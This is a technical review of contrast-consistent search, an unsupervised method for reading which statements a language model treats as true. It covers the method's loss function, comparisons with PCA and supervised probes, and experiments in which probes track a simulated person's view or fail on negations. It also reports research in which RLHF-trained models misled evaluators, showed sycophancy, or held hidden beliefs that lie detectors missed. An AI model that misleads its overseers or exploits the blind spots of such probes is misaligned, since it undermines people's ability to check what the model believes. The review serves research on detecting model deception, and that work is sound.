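# Critiques and failure modes of contrast-consistent search

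## How contrast-consistent search works and what was claimed for it

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for estimating which statements a language model treats as true. It uses the numbers the model computes internally while reading a text, and it needs no examples labeled with correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* out of concern that what a model writes may differ from what it has learned about the world.

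The worry comes from how developers train models. They first train a model to imitate human text, which contains common misconceptions, and then usually train it further on human ratings, which reward answers that look right to the rater. Neither objective is the same as truth, and Burns and colleagues argued that a bigger model probably won't close the gap, because the fault lies in the objective. Later evidence supports much of this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that an imperfect reward for human approval led models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only to imitate text already lean towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and lean further if the suggestion comes from a professor. They also found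 that after the later stages of training, models drop correct answers more readily when a user merely objects. But human raters may be less to blame than people often assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences and found only a modest preference for agreeable answers, often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

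Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where humans cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief tampers with the camera, the predicted image looks fine, but the system could hardly have predicted it without tracking the tampering internally. Suppose developers train a "reporter" to answer questions using the predictor's internal computations. The reporter could translate the predictor's representation of events into human terms, or it could work out what a human would believe after watching the video. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers wherever the human is right. Where the human labeller makes a mistake, training favours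 the reporter that imitates human belief, because it reproduces the mistake.

In *CCS-Lib*, a software package for this kind of research, Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) argue for doing without human labels for the same reason, because labels reflect human biases and the limits of human knowledge. Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that would hold in the worst case, while Burns and colleagues treated the problem as an empirical one that researchers could make progress on with the models they had.

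### Activations, probes and salience

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from these activations. CCS uses linear probes, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far along that direction each text lies. Researchers usually fit the weights to examples with correct labels, which gives a supervised probe, but CCS fits them without labels.

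Activations encode many properties of a text, such as its topic, its tone and its last word. A property is salient if it accounts for much of the variation in the activations. Salience matters more for a method without labels, because nothing in the data identifies the property the researcher is looking for.

### The algorithm

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that contain the same question followed by opposite answers. In an example from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, but the algorithm is given no label indicating which. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), usually at the last token.

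The two texts differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word. A probe could give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, and so be perfectly consistent while answering "Yes" to everything. Normalisation is meant to block this. It subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" texts, μ⁺, from each "Yes" text, and does likewise for "No":

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

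In a footnote to the first version of their paper, Burns and colleagues say that this subtraction is important for CCS to work at all and that rescaling the activations matters less. Vikrant Varma, one of the method's critics at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that in practice it is not at all clear that truth is all that remains after the subtraction.

Next comes the probe itself, which maps a normalised activation to a probability that the text is true:

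p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the CCS loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand part is the consistency term. It is zero when the probabilities of the two texts add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand part, the confidence term, is zero when the probe gives at least one of the texts a probability of 0. For a new question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

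prediction = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The prediction is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which counts as a "Yes".

Each term alone can be minimised by a useless probe. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent, and only the confidence term penalises it, by 0.25. A probe that answers 0 to everything satisfies the confidence term, but the consistency term penalises it by 1. Roger (2023) points out in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* that the best constant answer is 0.4, for a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The loss is slightly biased towards low probabilities, which is why this optimum is below 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues later removed the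 bias with a symmetric version of the loss.

The confidence term does more than rule out the answer 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on the language model Llama-2-7b with one term at a time. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone 81%, and the consistency term alone 60%. Preventing the useless solution by other means did not make up for the missing confidence term. Their explanation is that confident probabilities require activations that lie far out along the chosen direction, so the term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and thus towards salient features. This counts against the original account of CCS, which attributes the method's success mainly to logical consistency.

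The outcome also depends on the random values from which training starts. Burns and colleagues therefore trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels. The problem persists with newer models. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that only 70 of 100 CCS runs on Google's Gemma 3 reached 90% accuracy on generic factual questions.

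### Which side means "true"

If the two probabilities in the example are swapped, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, the loss is still 0.05. But the prediction is now 0.15, so the probe's answer to whether cats are mammals is "No". A probe that is wrong about every question can therefore have the same loss as one that is right about every question. CCS only sorts questions into two groups, and another method is needed to determine which is the "Yes" group.

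For each test set, Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy under both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the probe's outputs, and reported the higher one. As Roger notes, this takes one bit of information from the test labels. It also means that no CCS score can fall below 50%, so a probe that has learned nothing will tend to score somewhat above chance. One bit is very little compared with hundreds of labelled examples, but it means that describing the method as purely unsupervised is not quite accurate.

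The paper sketches a way to identify the "true" group without the one bit of supervision. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction must be false. The group that contains the conjunction is therefore the "false" group, provided the model can handle conjunctions. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, 2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. Laurito and colleagues avoid the ambiguity about which group is true with a learned rescaling of the probe's output.

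### The results of 2022

The original experiments used RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0, which are now several generations old. Burns and colleagues turned ten standard datasets into two-way questions, such as whether a review is positive or negative, which topic a news article covers, which ending is right for a story and whether one sentence follows from another. They balanced the labels in each dataset, drew 1,000 examples from each (500 from the smallest), and used 60% of these for training and 40% for testing.

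The researchers mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot answers, where the model sees a question without worked examples and the more probable answer counts as its choice. Models often favour one answer word regardless of the question, so the researchers calibrated these answers by moving the threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side. They used a supervised probe as an upper bound. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

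| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The main result was that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for zero-shot prompting. T5 accounts for more than half of that gap, and without T5 the average advantage of CCS shrinks to about two points. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points against 6.1. It was surprising at the time that a method using neither labels nor model outputs could compete at all, though simpler clustering methods in the same paper did nearly as well.

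A test with misleading prompts was more relevant to ELK. The researchers put a string of absurd answers before each question, for example that a telescope works by means of beams from the eye. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it appears that a model can write falsehoods while its activations still represent the truth. The prefix barely affected most of the other models, and GPT-J's zero-shot answers improved. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may simply reflect an unusual prompt. The UnifiedQA result also depended on using activations from the encoder, which reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

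A test on Amazon reviews gave better evidence that CCS doesn't merely copy the model's output. Burns and colleagues gave DeBERTa prompts with the answer word in the middle, so that its output at the last token carried little useful information. Zero-shot accuracy was 71.6%, while CCS reached 93.7%. Probes also transferred between tasks. After training on Amazon reviews alone, CCS averaged 71.8% across the datasets, which the researchers took as a sign that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task. They did not test models that actively lie, because they lacked a suitable set-up, and they noted that the method can only work if the model evaluates the truth of a text while reading it.

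### The two claims that later work tested

The argument for CCS was that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy. This is partly right. The topic of a question is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so a probe for topic would tend to give both halves the same probability, and the loss cannot fall below 0.20 when it does. But a feature only has to reverse between "Yes" and "No" to satisfy the properties. Whether a particular person would give that answer also reverses, as Varma explained to Filan, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features of the questions can satisfy the loss equally well.

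Burns had anticipated part of this objection. In December 2022 he accepted that a future model might represent both its own belief and "what a human would say", and that CCS might find the wrong one. But he also claimed that such truth-like features would be few. Roger quotes him as expecting that only "a small number of remaining bits" would be needed to identify the model's beliefs, where one bit decides between two candidates and ten bits between 1,024. Researchers could list the candidates by repeatedly searching for low-loss directions that do not correlate with those already found, then check each one. For example, on a question that no human can answer, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident. The plan works only if the list of candidates is short and includes the model's own belief.

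## Comparisons with PCA, random probes and supervised probes

The first serious doubt about the CCS loss came from a table in the original paper. Burns and colleagues had also tested two simpler methods that use the same contrast pairs and normalisation but have no consistency or confidence term. Both subtract the activation of each "No" text from that of its "Yes" partner. The first method, principal component analysis (PCA) on contrast differences, finds the direction in which these differences vary most, called the top principal component, and answers each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. The second looks for a direction along which the differences form two separate clusters.

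CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, the clump search 69.8% and PCA 69.2%. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in May 2023 that the simple methods get 97 to 98% of the accuracy of CCS, which suggests that the accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the loss. These percentages somewhat overstate how close the methods are, since guessing already gets 50%. PCA's gain over guessing is about nine tenths of CCS's, and its gain over zero-shot prompting (67.2%) is half of CCS's.

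The averages also leave out T0, on which CCS beat PCA by 77.6% to 58.9%. T0 had already been trained on the datasets, but that is a weaker reason to exclude it when comparing two probes on the same activations. On RoBERTa, however, PCA beat CCS by 64.6% to 62.1%. The resistance to misleading prompts does not depend on the loss either. When a string of absurd answers preceded each question, PCA still averaged 70.0% and the clump search 70.3%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the constant b, which lets CCS shift its threshold while the other two methods fix theirs at zero.

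Farquhar and colleagues checked how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer, since two methods with the same accuracy can be right about different questions. If methods with accuracies a and b made their mistakes independently, they would agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, which is 68% if both are right 80% of the time. The observed agreement was higher than this for every combination of model and dataset. This fits Emmons's view, but the test is weak because any two probes on the same activations will tend to fail on the same hard questions.

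### Why variance already rewards consistency

A short calculation shows why PCA comes so close. Take any direction in the space of activations, and let X and Y be the positions along it of the "Yes" text and the "No" text of a pair. Normalisation has already set the averages of X and Y to zero, so the variance of their difference is simply the average of its square. Writing E for the average over all pairs:

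Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

Schouten and Bloem also use this decomposition and credit it to Nora Belrose and colleagues. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A pair at 1 and −1 contributes 4, while a pair at 1 and 1 contributes nothing. A pair at 0.1 and −0.1 is perfectly consistent but contributes only 0.04. PCA therefore implicitly rewards both confidence and consistency, which the CCS loss includes as explicit terms.

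CCS also depends on variance. The confidence term alone does far better than the consistency term alone on other datasets as well as the film reviews discussed earlier. On five datasets that CCS handles well, Schouten and Bloem's figures average 96% with both terms, 94% with only the confidence term and 65% with only the consistency term. On the film reviews, probes trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one). Probes trained for consistency alone hardly pointed in the high-variance directions. A probe can satisfy the consistency term by using a direction in which the activations barely vary, because every text then gets a probability near 0.5.

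However, PCA and CCS trade variance against consistency differently. Suppose the two texts in every pair have values of 1 and −1 along the truth direction, so that their differences have a variance of 4. Along another direction, the two texts' values are independent, each with a variance of 3. Their differences then have a variance of 6, and PCA picks this wrong direction. CCS would not, because the unrelated values would often give both texts a high probability, which raises the loss.

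Schouten and Bloem appear to have found this failure in Llama-2-7b. They read the activations once at the answer word and once at the full stop after it. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and each CCS figure is the median of 30 runs.

| Dataset | CCS, answer word | PCA, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
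| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 86 | 77 | 85 | 81 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 55 | 54 | 47 | 49 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 50 | 49 | 57 | 58 |

PCA matched CCS on almost every dataset when both read activations at the answer word. At the full stop, PCA dropped to near chance on three datasets where CCS stayed above 90%. Lower-ranked components still carried the information: the second reached 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth reached 94% on comparisons. Burns and colleagues' main experiments in 2022 read activations at the end of the answer, the position that suits PCA best. The near-tie on which Emmons based his argument is therefore partly a result of that choice, and the CCS loss does contribute something at other positions.

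That contribution may not require the CCS loss. Schouten and Bloem also tried a method that drops the two variance terms from the formula above and keeps only −2E[XY]. At the full stop, it scored 93% on comparisons, 99% on cities and 93% on Amazon reviews, as good as CCS or slightly better. A standard matrix calculation solves it exactly, so the result does not depend on random starting values.

### When the pairs differ in more than truth

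On the harder datasets, CCS results depend a good deal on the starting values. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem's 30 runs at the answer word ranged from 49% to 90%. On the cities dataset, all 30 runs reached 99%.

Their method suggests why CCS is unreliable on some datasets. It returns a ranked list of mutually perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two halves of the pairs oppose each other along it. If the "Yes" and "No" texts differ in only one respect, the first eigenvalue should be well separated from the rest. This is true for Amazon reviews, but the eigenvalues for SNLI are spread out, and they are generally more spread out on the datasets where CCS is unreliable.

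The most instructive case is COPA, a dataset in which each question describes an event and asks which of two statements is more likely to be its cause or effect. CCS did little better than guessing on it, though one run reached 68%. Two eigenvalues stood out, so Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme values along the top direction. This direction separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer that the guests went hungry scored 3.2, and the answer that they were gracious scored −2.3. Both values were close to zero when neither answer was especially unpleasant, as in a question about whether pressing the gas pedal makes the car accelerate or opens its door. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

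The eigenvalues are a useful warning sign that requires no labels, but they don't identify which of the two directions is truth. Schouten and Bloem needed the correct answers to establish that it was the second. Ordinary PCA had the same ambiguity, as its first component scored 54% and its second 71%, so the problem lies more with the contrast pairs than with any particular loss. Sentiment was already present in COPA, an ordinary benchmark that Burns and colleagues had used, and nobody added it as a distractor.

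### Random probes and twenty directions

On easier data, even untrained probes can do well. In *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, Roger tested CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. He also measured random probes, which have the random weights that CCS starts from and no training. On some of the easy datasets, these averaged 75% accuracy. The one bit taken from the test labels explains very little of this, since with 400 test questions it would raise the accuracy of random guessing only to about 52%.

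CCS still did better than random probes. Burns replied in the comments that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth. He doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, but agreed that later work should use them as a baseline. High scores for random probes also support his claim that truth, or something closely correlated with it, is salient in these models. However, when random probes score well on a dataset, a good score there is little evidence of a method's quality.

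Roger next tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. Using an idea from Nora Belrose, he ran CCS repeatedly and required each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For UnifiedQA, with one probe trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% after the first direction was excluded and declined only slightly over 20 rounds. Burns had expected to need only a few bits to identify the model's beliefs, but Roger estimated that it would take 20 or more, because combinations of the 20 directions are often good candidates too.

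Burns's answer to this is convincing on the point it addresses. He cared about how many directions give *different* answers, and many planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions. In an example from the same discussion, every true text sits at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier, and all the coordinates give the same answers even though they are perpendicular to one another. Roger's 20 directions therefore show that CCS does not locate truth geometrically, but not that the model contains 20 rival notions of truth.

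In another experiment, Roger removed a single direction from the data, the difference between the average activations of true and false texts. CCS and supervised probes both fell to about 50% accuracy. Burns read this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. But other commenters pointed out that much the same happens with artificial data containing two separate predictive features, because once two groups have the same average, a linear classifier can usually do little to separate them. The result does show that CCS is a poor tool for removing information about truth from a model, since removing the direction it finds changes almost nothing.

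The most damaging of these tests for the original account of CCS found that trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on test questions than a probe that always outputs 0.4. That probe has a loss of 0.2, the lowest possible for a constant output p, because the slope of p² + (2p − 1)² is 10p − 4, which is zero at p = 0.4. The trained probes often gave both halves of a pair a very high probability, or both a very low one. A probe can still classify such pairs correctly. If it gives the correct "Yes" text 0.95 and the false "No" text 0.90, the loss is about 1.5, but the prediction is ½ (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.525, which counts as a "Yes". Burns confirmed that the histogram of neatly separated predictions in the original paper showed training data.

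Burns didn't think the difference between training and test data was essential, because CCS needs no labels and one can always add the questions of interest to the training set. He also cared more about accuracy than loss. This is a fair defence of CCS as a clustering method, but it gives less support to the argument that CCS finds truth *because* truth is consistent, since the probe's outputs on new questions are often inconsistent. Roger recommended more data or stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) for anyone who wants features that are truth-like in being consistent.

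Some of Roger's results favour CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each, so CCS does not just find a new quirk in every dataset. Different starting values also led to similar directions, at least where accuracy was high. Their cosine similarities were around 0.4, compared with typically about 0.03 for two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the size Roger gives for UnifiedQA. Schouten and Bloem's results suggest that this stability disappears on harder datasets.

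### What labels add

In the 2022 results, the average accuracies of CCS and PCA differed by two points. A supervised probe averaged 83.7%, which was 12.5 points higher than CCS, with a gap of 17.7 points on RoBERTa and 7.7 on UnifiedQA. The supervised probe has the same linear form as CCS, so the activations must contain information about the correct answers that CCS misses. Roger found the same on GPT-J when he added a phrase such as "That's right!" to the end of each text. CCS on the last layer became much less accurate, while a supervised probe on the same layer was unaffected. CCS was more accurate when it used activations from eight layers earlier.

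In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on newer models using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also asked each model directly whether an answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes".

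| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

On questions that invite misconceptions, the kind Burns and colleagues designed it for, CCS is close to useless on GPT-2 but quite good on the two larger models, where it beats asking the model directly by a wide margin. On more ordinary questions, the advantage of probing the activations largely disappears. Asking Qwen2-7B directly scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three other datasets, about as good as a supervised classifier on the activations.

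However, a supervised classifier can do well with only a few labels. Cho and colleagues also built a simple classifier that uses the labels to reduce the activations to eight dimensions, then assigns each answer to the nearer of two averages, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones. On Qwen2-7B it reached 0.78 with 25 labelled answers and 0.83 with 50. By that rough measure, CCS replaces a few dozen labels. This is little advantage if people can reliably label even a small sample of the questions, so the case for CCS has to rest on questions where they can't.

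Supervised probes also struggle to generalize to other datasets. Cho and colleagues' probes, when trained on TruthfulQA alone, averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. The lowest average was for Mistral-7B, which scored at least 0.92 on TruthfulQA itself. Training on several datasets together raised the range to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models tuned to follow instructions. These scores were for answers that the researchers supplied. When Qwen2-7B instead chose its own answers to multiple-choice questions, the simple classifier's score fell from 0.96 to 0.69.

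The scores for CCS and the other methods all measure agreement with answers that people have marked as correct. This leaves the same ambiguity as the two reporters in the diamond example, because a probe for informed human opinion can score as well as a probe for the model's knowledge. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will lose points wherever the model is mistaken. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is currently no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. The 83.7% ceiling therefore applies to predicting human labels, and a probe could approach it without getting better at detecting what the model knows.

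Cho and colleagues tested the supervised direction by pushing Qwen2-7B's activations along it while the model generated answers. The error rate was 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct", while pushes in random directions made almost no difference. So the direction plays some part in producing answers and doesn't merely correlate with the labels. But the researchers used human labels both to find the direction and to score the answers, so the experiment cannot separate the model's beliefs from its predictions of what people accept as true.

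## Experiments with distracting features, changed prompts and unbalanced data

The distracting feature in COPA was accidental, but Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features deliberately, so they knew what else a probe might find. They changed only the text of the prompt and compared the results with those from an ordinary prompt. They used T5, a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On these models they tested CCS, PCA and k-means, which sorts the contrast differences into two clusters. They used random probes as a floor for performance and supervised probes as a ceiling.

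Farquhar and colleagues ran each method 50 times with different random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. The results therefore show how much CCS solutions vary, but not how often the original procedure would have picked a bad one.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

In the simplest test, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of half of the film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. PCA and k-means grouped the prompts by the added word instead. The CCS results varied with the random seed, and many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

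The added word, like the topic of a question, is the same in both halves of a pair, so it can't satisfy the loss by itself. The likely explanation is that the model also represents the combination of added word and answer word, which does reverse within a pair. The activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews, but the added word was more prominent in plots.

Which feature the methods find depends on the data and the model. On DBpedia, a dataset of short texts labeled by topic, the correct answer was more prominent than the added word in Chinchilla, and PCA and k-means still found it. The instruction-tuned T5 was also less affected by the added word, though some of its CCS probes detected it.

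The next prompt used a more realistic distractor, a stated opinion. It described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and added that she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly, and this time the CCS probes did not split between the two. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the original T5, but it took several in the instruction-tuned T5.

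Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text matched, rather than what Alice believed. The probes failed to find the sentiment either way, but the difference matters for ELK because better prompts could remove a word-matching feature more easily than a feature for another person's beliefs.

The third experiment avoided this ambiguity by never stating Alice's answer to the question being asked. Instead, the prompt gave worked examples of Alice identifying the topics of texts. She answered correctly except on texts about companies, where she always answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test questions were about companies. Almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on these questions but did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct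 answer on companies too.

This is the best evidence that CCS can find a simulated person's view instead of the truth, but it comes from one model. The instruction-tuned T5 was accurate with either prompt, and the probes on the original T5 seem mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no CCS probe followed Alice's view, and PCA was right about every company. The model's own answers did follow her view, and their accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. So here the probes recovered correct answers when the output was wrong, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B is too small to represent Alice's view as clearly as Chinchilla does. If so, the problem would get worse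 with larger models, but they did not test any.

Personas can also make other probes less reliable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs and tested eight existing lie-detection probes on them. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt.

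In all of these experiments, the researchers put the character into the prompt. The deeper worry is that CCS might find beliefs that a model represents without any such cue, and Farquhar and colleagues had less success testing this. They assembled statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would find the beliefs of political groups. The probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The researchers thought Chinchilla might be too weak or their code might contain a bug, and they knew some probes had failed to generalize beyond the training set. Most of them still considered their hypothesis 90 to 95% likely, though less likely than before. They based that confidence mostly on conceptual arguments, since the experiment gave no support.

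### The wording of the prompt

The wording of a prompt can change what a probe finds even without a planted distractor. Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts on TruthfulQA: a plain one, one that told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and one that attributed those same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, both longer prompts gave higher accuracy than the plain one, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and accuracy on the original T5 mostly stayed at chance.

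The researchers argued that a method that detects knowledge should not be sensitive to such instructions. This overlooks the possibility that a model told to watch out for myths might evaluate an answer more carefully, so that its activations would contain better information. Laurito and colleagues provide a useful check using CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. They chose it because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and their own TruthfulQA results varied too much to support a conclusion. The table gives the accuracies on Mistral-7B in per cent.

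| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe did equally well with every prompt, so information about the correct answers was always available. The prompt changed how easily an unsupervised method could find it. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' broader point that a plain prompt isn't a safe default. Without labels, a researcher has no principled way to choose the wording that makes truth the most salient feature.

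### Sentences and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on three late layers of Meta's LLaMA 30b, using simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The CCS loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.013, far below 0.20, the lowest loss possible when every sentence gets the same probability. But accuracy was only 50 to 57%, hardly better than guessing.

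Those losses come from nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned to detect negation. Their average output was at least 0.97 for plain sentences and at most 0.04 for negated ones. Normalisation makes the averages of the two groups equal, but a nonlinear probe, unlike a linear one, can use other differences between them, as Filan pointed out and the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024), acknowledges. Linear probes still did no better. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary by the same two philosophers, gives their accuracy as 53 to 56%, with losses of 0.002 to 0.004. These probes had found some other direction that gave a low loss but had nothing to do with truth.

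However, the CCS loss may not be the only cause of these failures. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained supervised probes on the same layers. These classified 81 to 83% of plain scientific statements correctly, but only 37 to 41% of negated ones. Accuracy on the negations rose to only 53 to 60% after they added negated statements about companies and the plain versions of the scientific statements to the training data. The late layers of this model may not contain a truth feature that is easy to read off for both kinds of statement. A commenter on the summary suggested that middle layers would have been a better choice.

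Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument does not depend on the choice of layer. They point out that for any statement x and any property P, the laws of probability guarantee that

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

For example, a probe could output whether an un-negated sentence is both true and commonly believed, output the opposite for its negation, and still be perfectly consistent. Requiring the probe to satisfy the other laws of probability would rule out some properties but would not isolate truth.

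This example is weaker than it looks, because the probe has to treat a statement and its negation differently. If it tested both for "true and commonly believed", it would assign a probability of 0 to both a truth that most people reject and its negation, which the consistency term penalises. "Most people believe this", which they also mention, is a better example because the answer usually reverses when the statement is negated.

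They also argue that CCS outputs do not measure the model's confidence. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are consistent, but the confidence term penalises them by 0.4² = 0.16. The penalty for 0.99 and 0.01 is almost zero, so training pushes the outputs towards the extremes regardless of the model's confidence.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concludes that current lie detectors still cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Cooney built 13 test models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations were much less accurate on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt.

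### When most of the correct answers are "Yes"

Normalisation can also erase the feature that CCS is meant to find. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets so "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. Suppose true texts have a value of +1 along the truth direction and false texts have a value of −1. The table shows what normalisation does to the "Yes" texts of four questions.

| Questions where "Yes" is correct | "Yes" texts before | Their average | "Yes" texts after |
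|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 3 of 4 | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +0.5 | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 |
| 4 of 4 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The "No" texts follow the same pattern with the signs reversed. If "Yes" is always correct, "Yes" and "true" are the same thing in the data, so subtracting the effect of "Yes" also removes the effect of truth. If "Yes" is correct three times out of four, the difference between true and false remains, but the true "Yes" texts move closer to zero. Real activations are noisier than this, so some true texts will end up on the wrong side of zero. For example, if one of the three true texts had started at +0.2, the average would be +0.3 and that text would end at −0.1.

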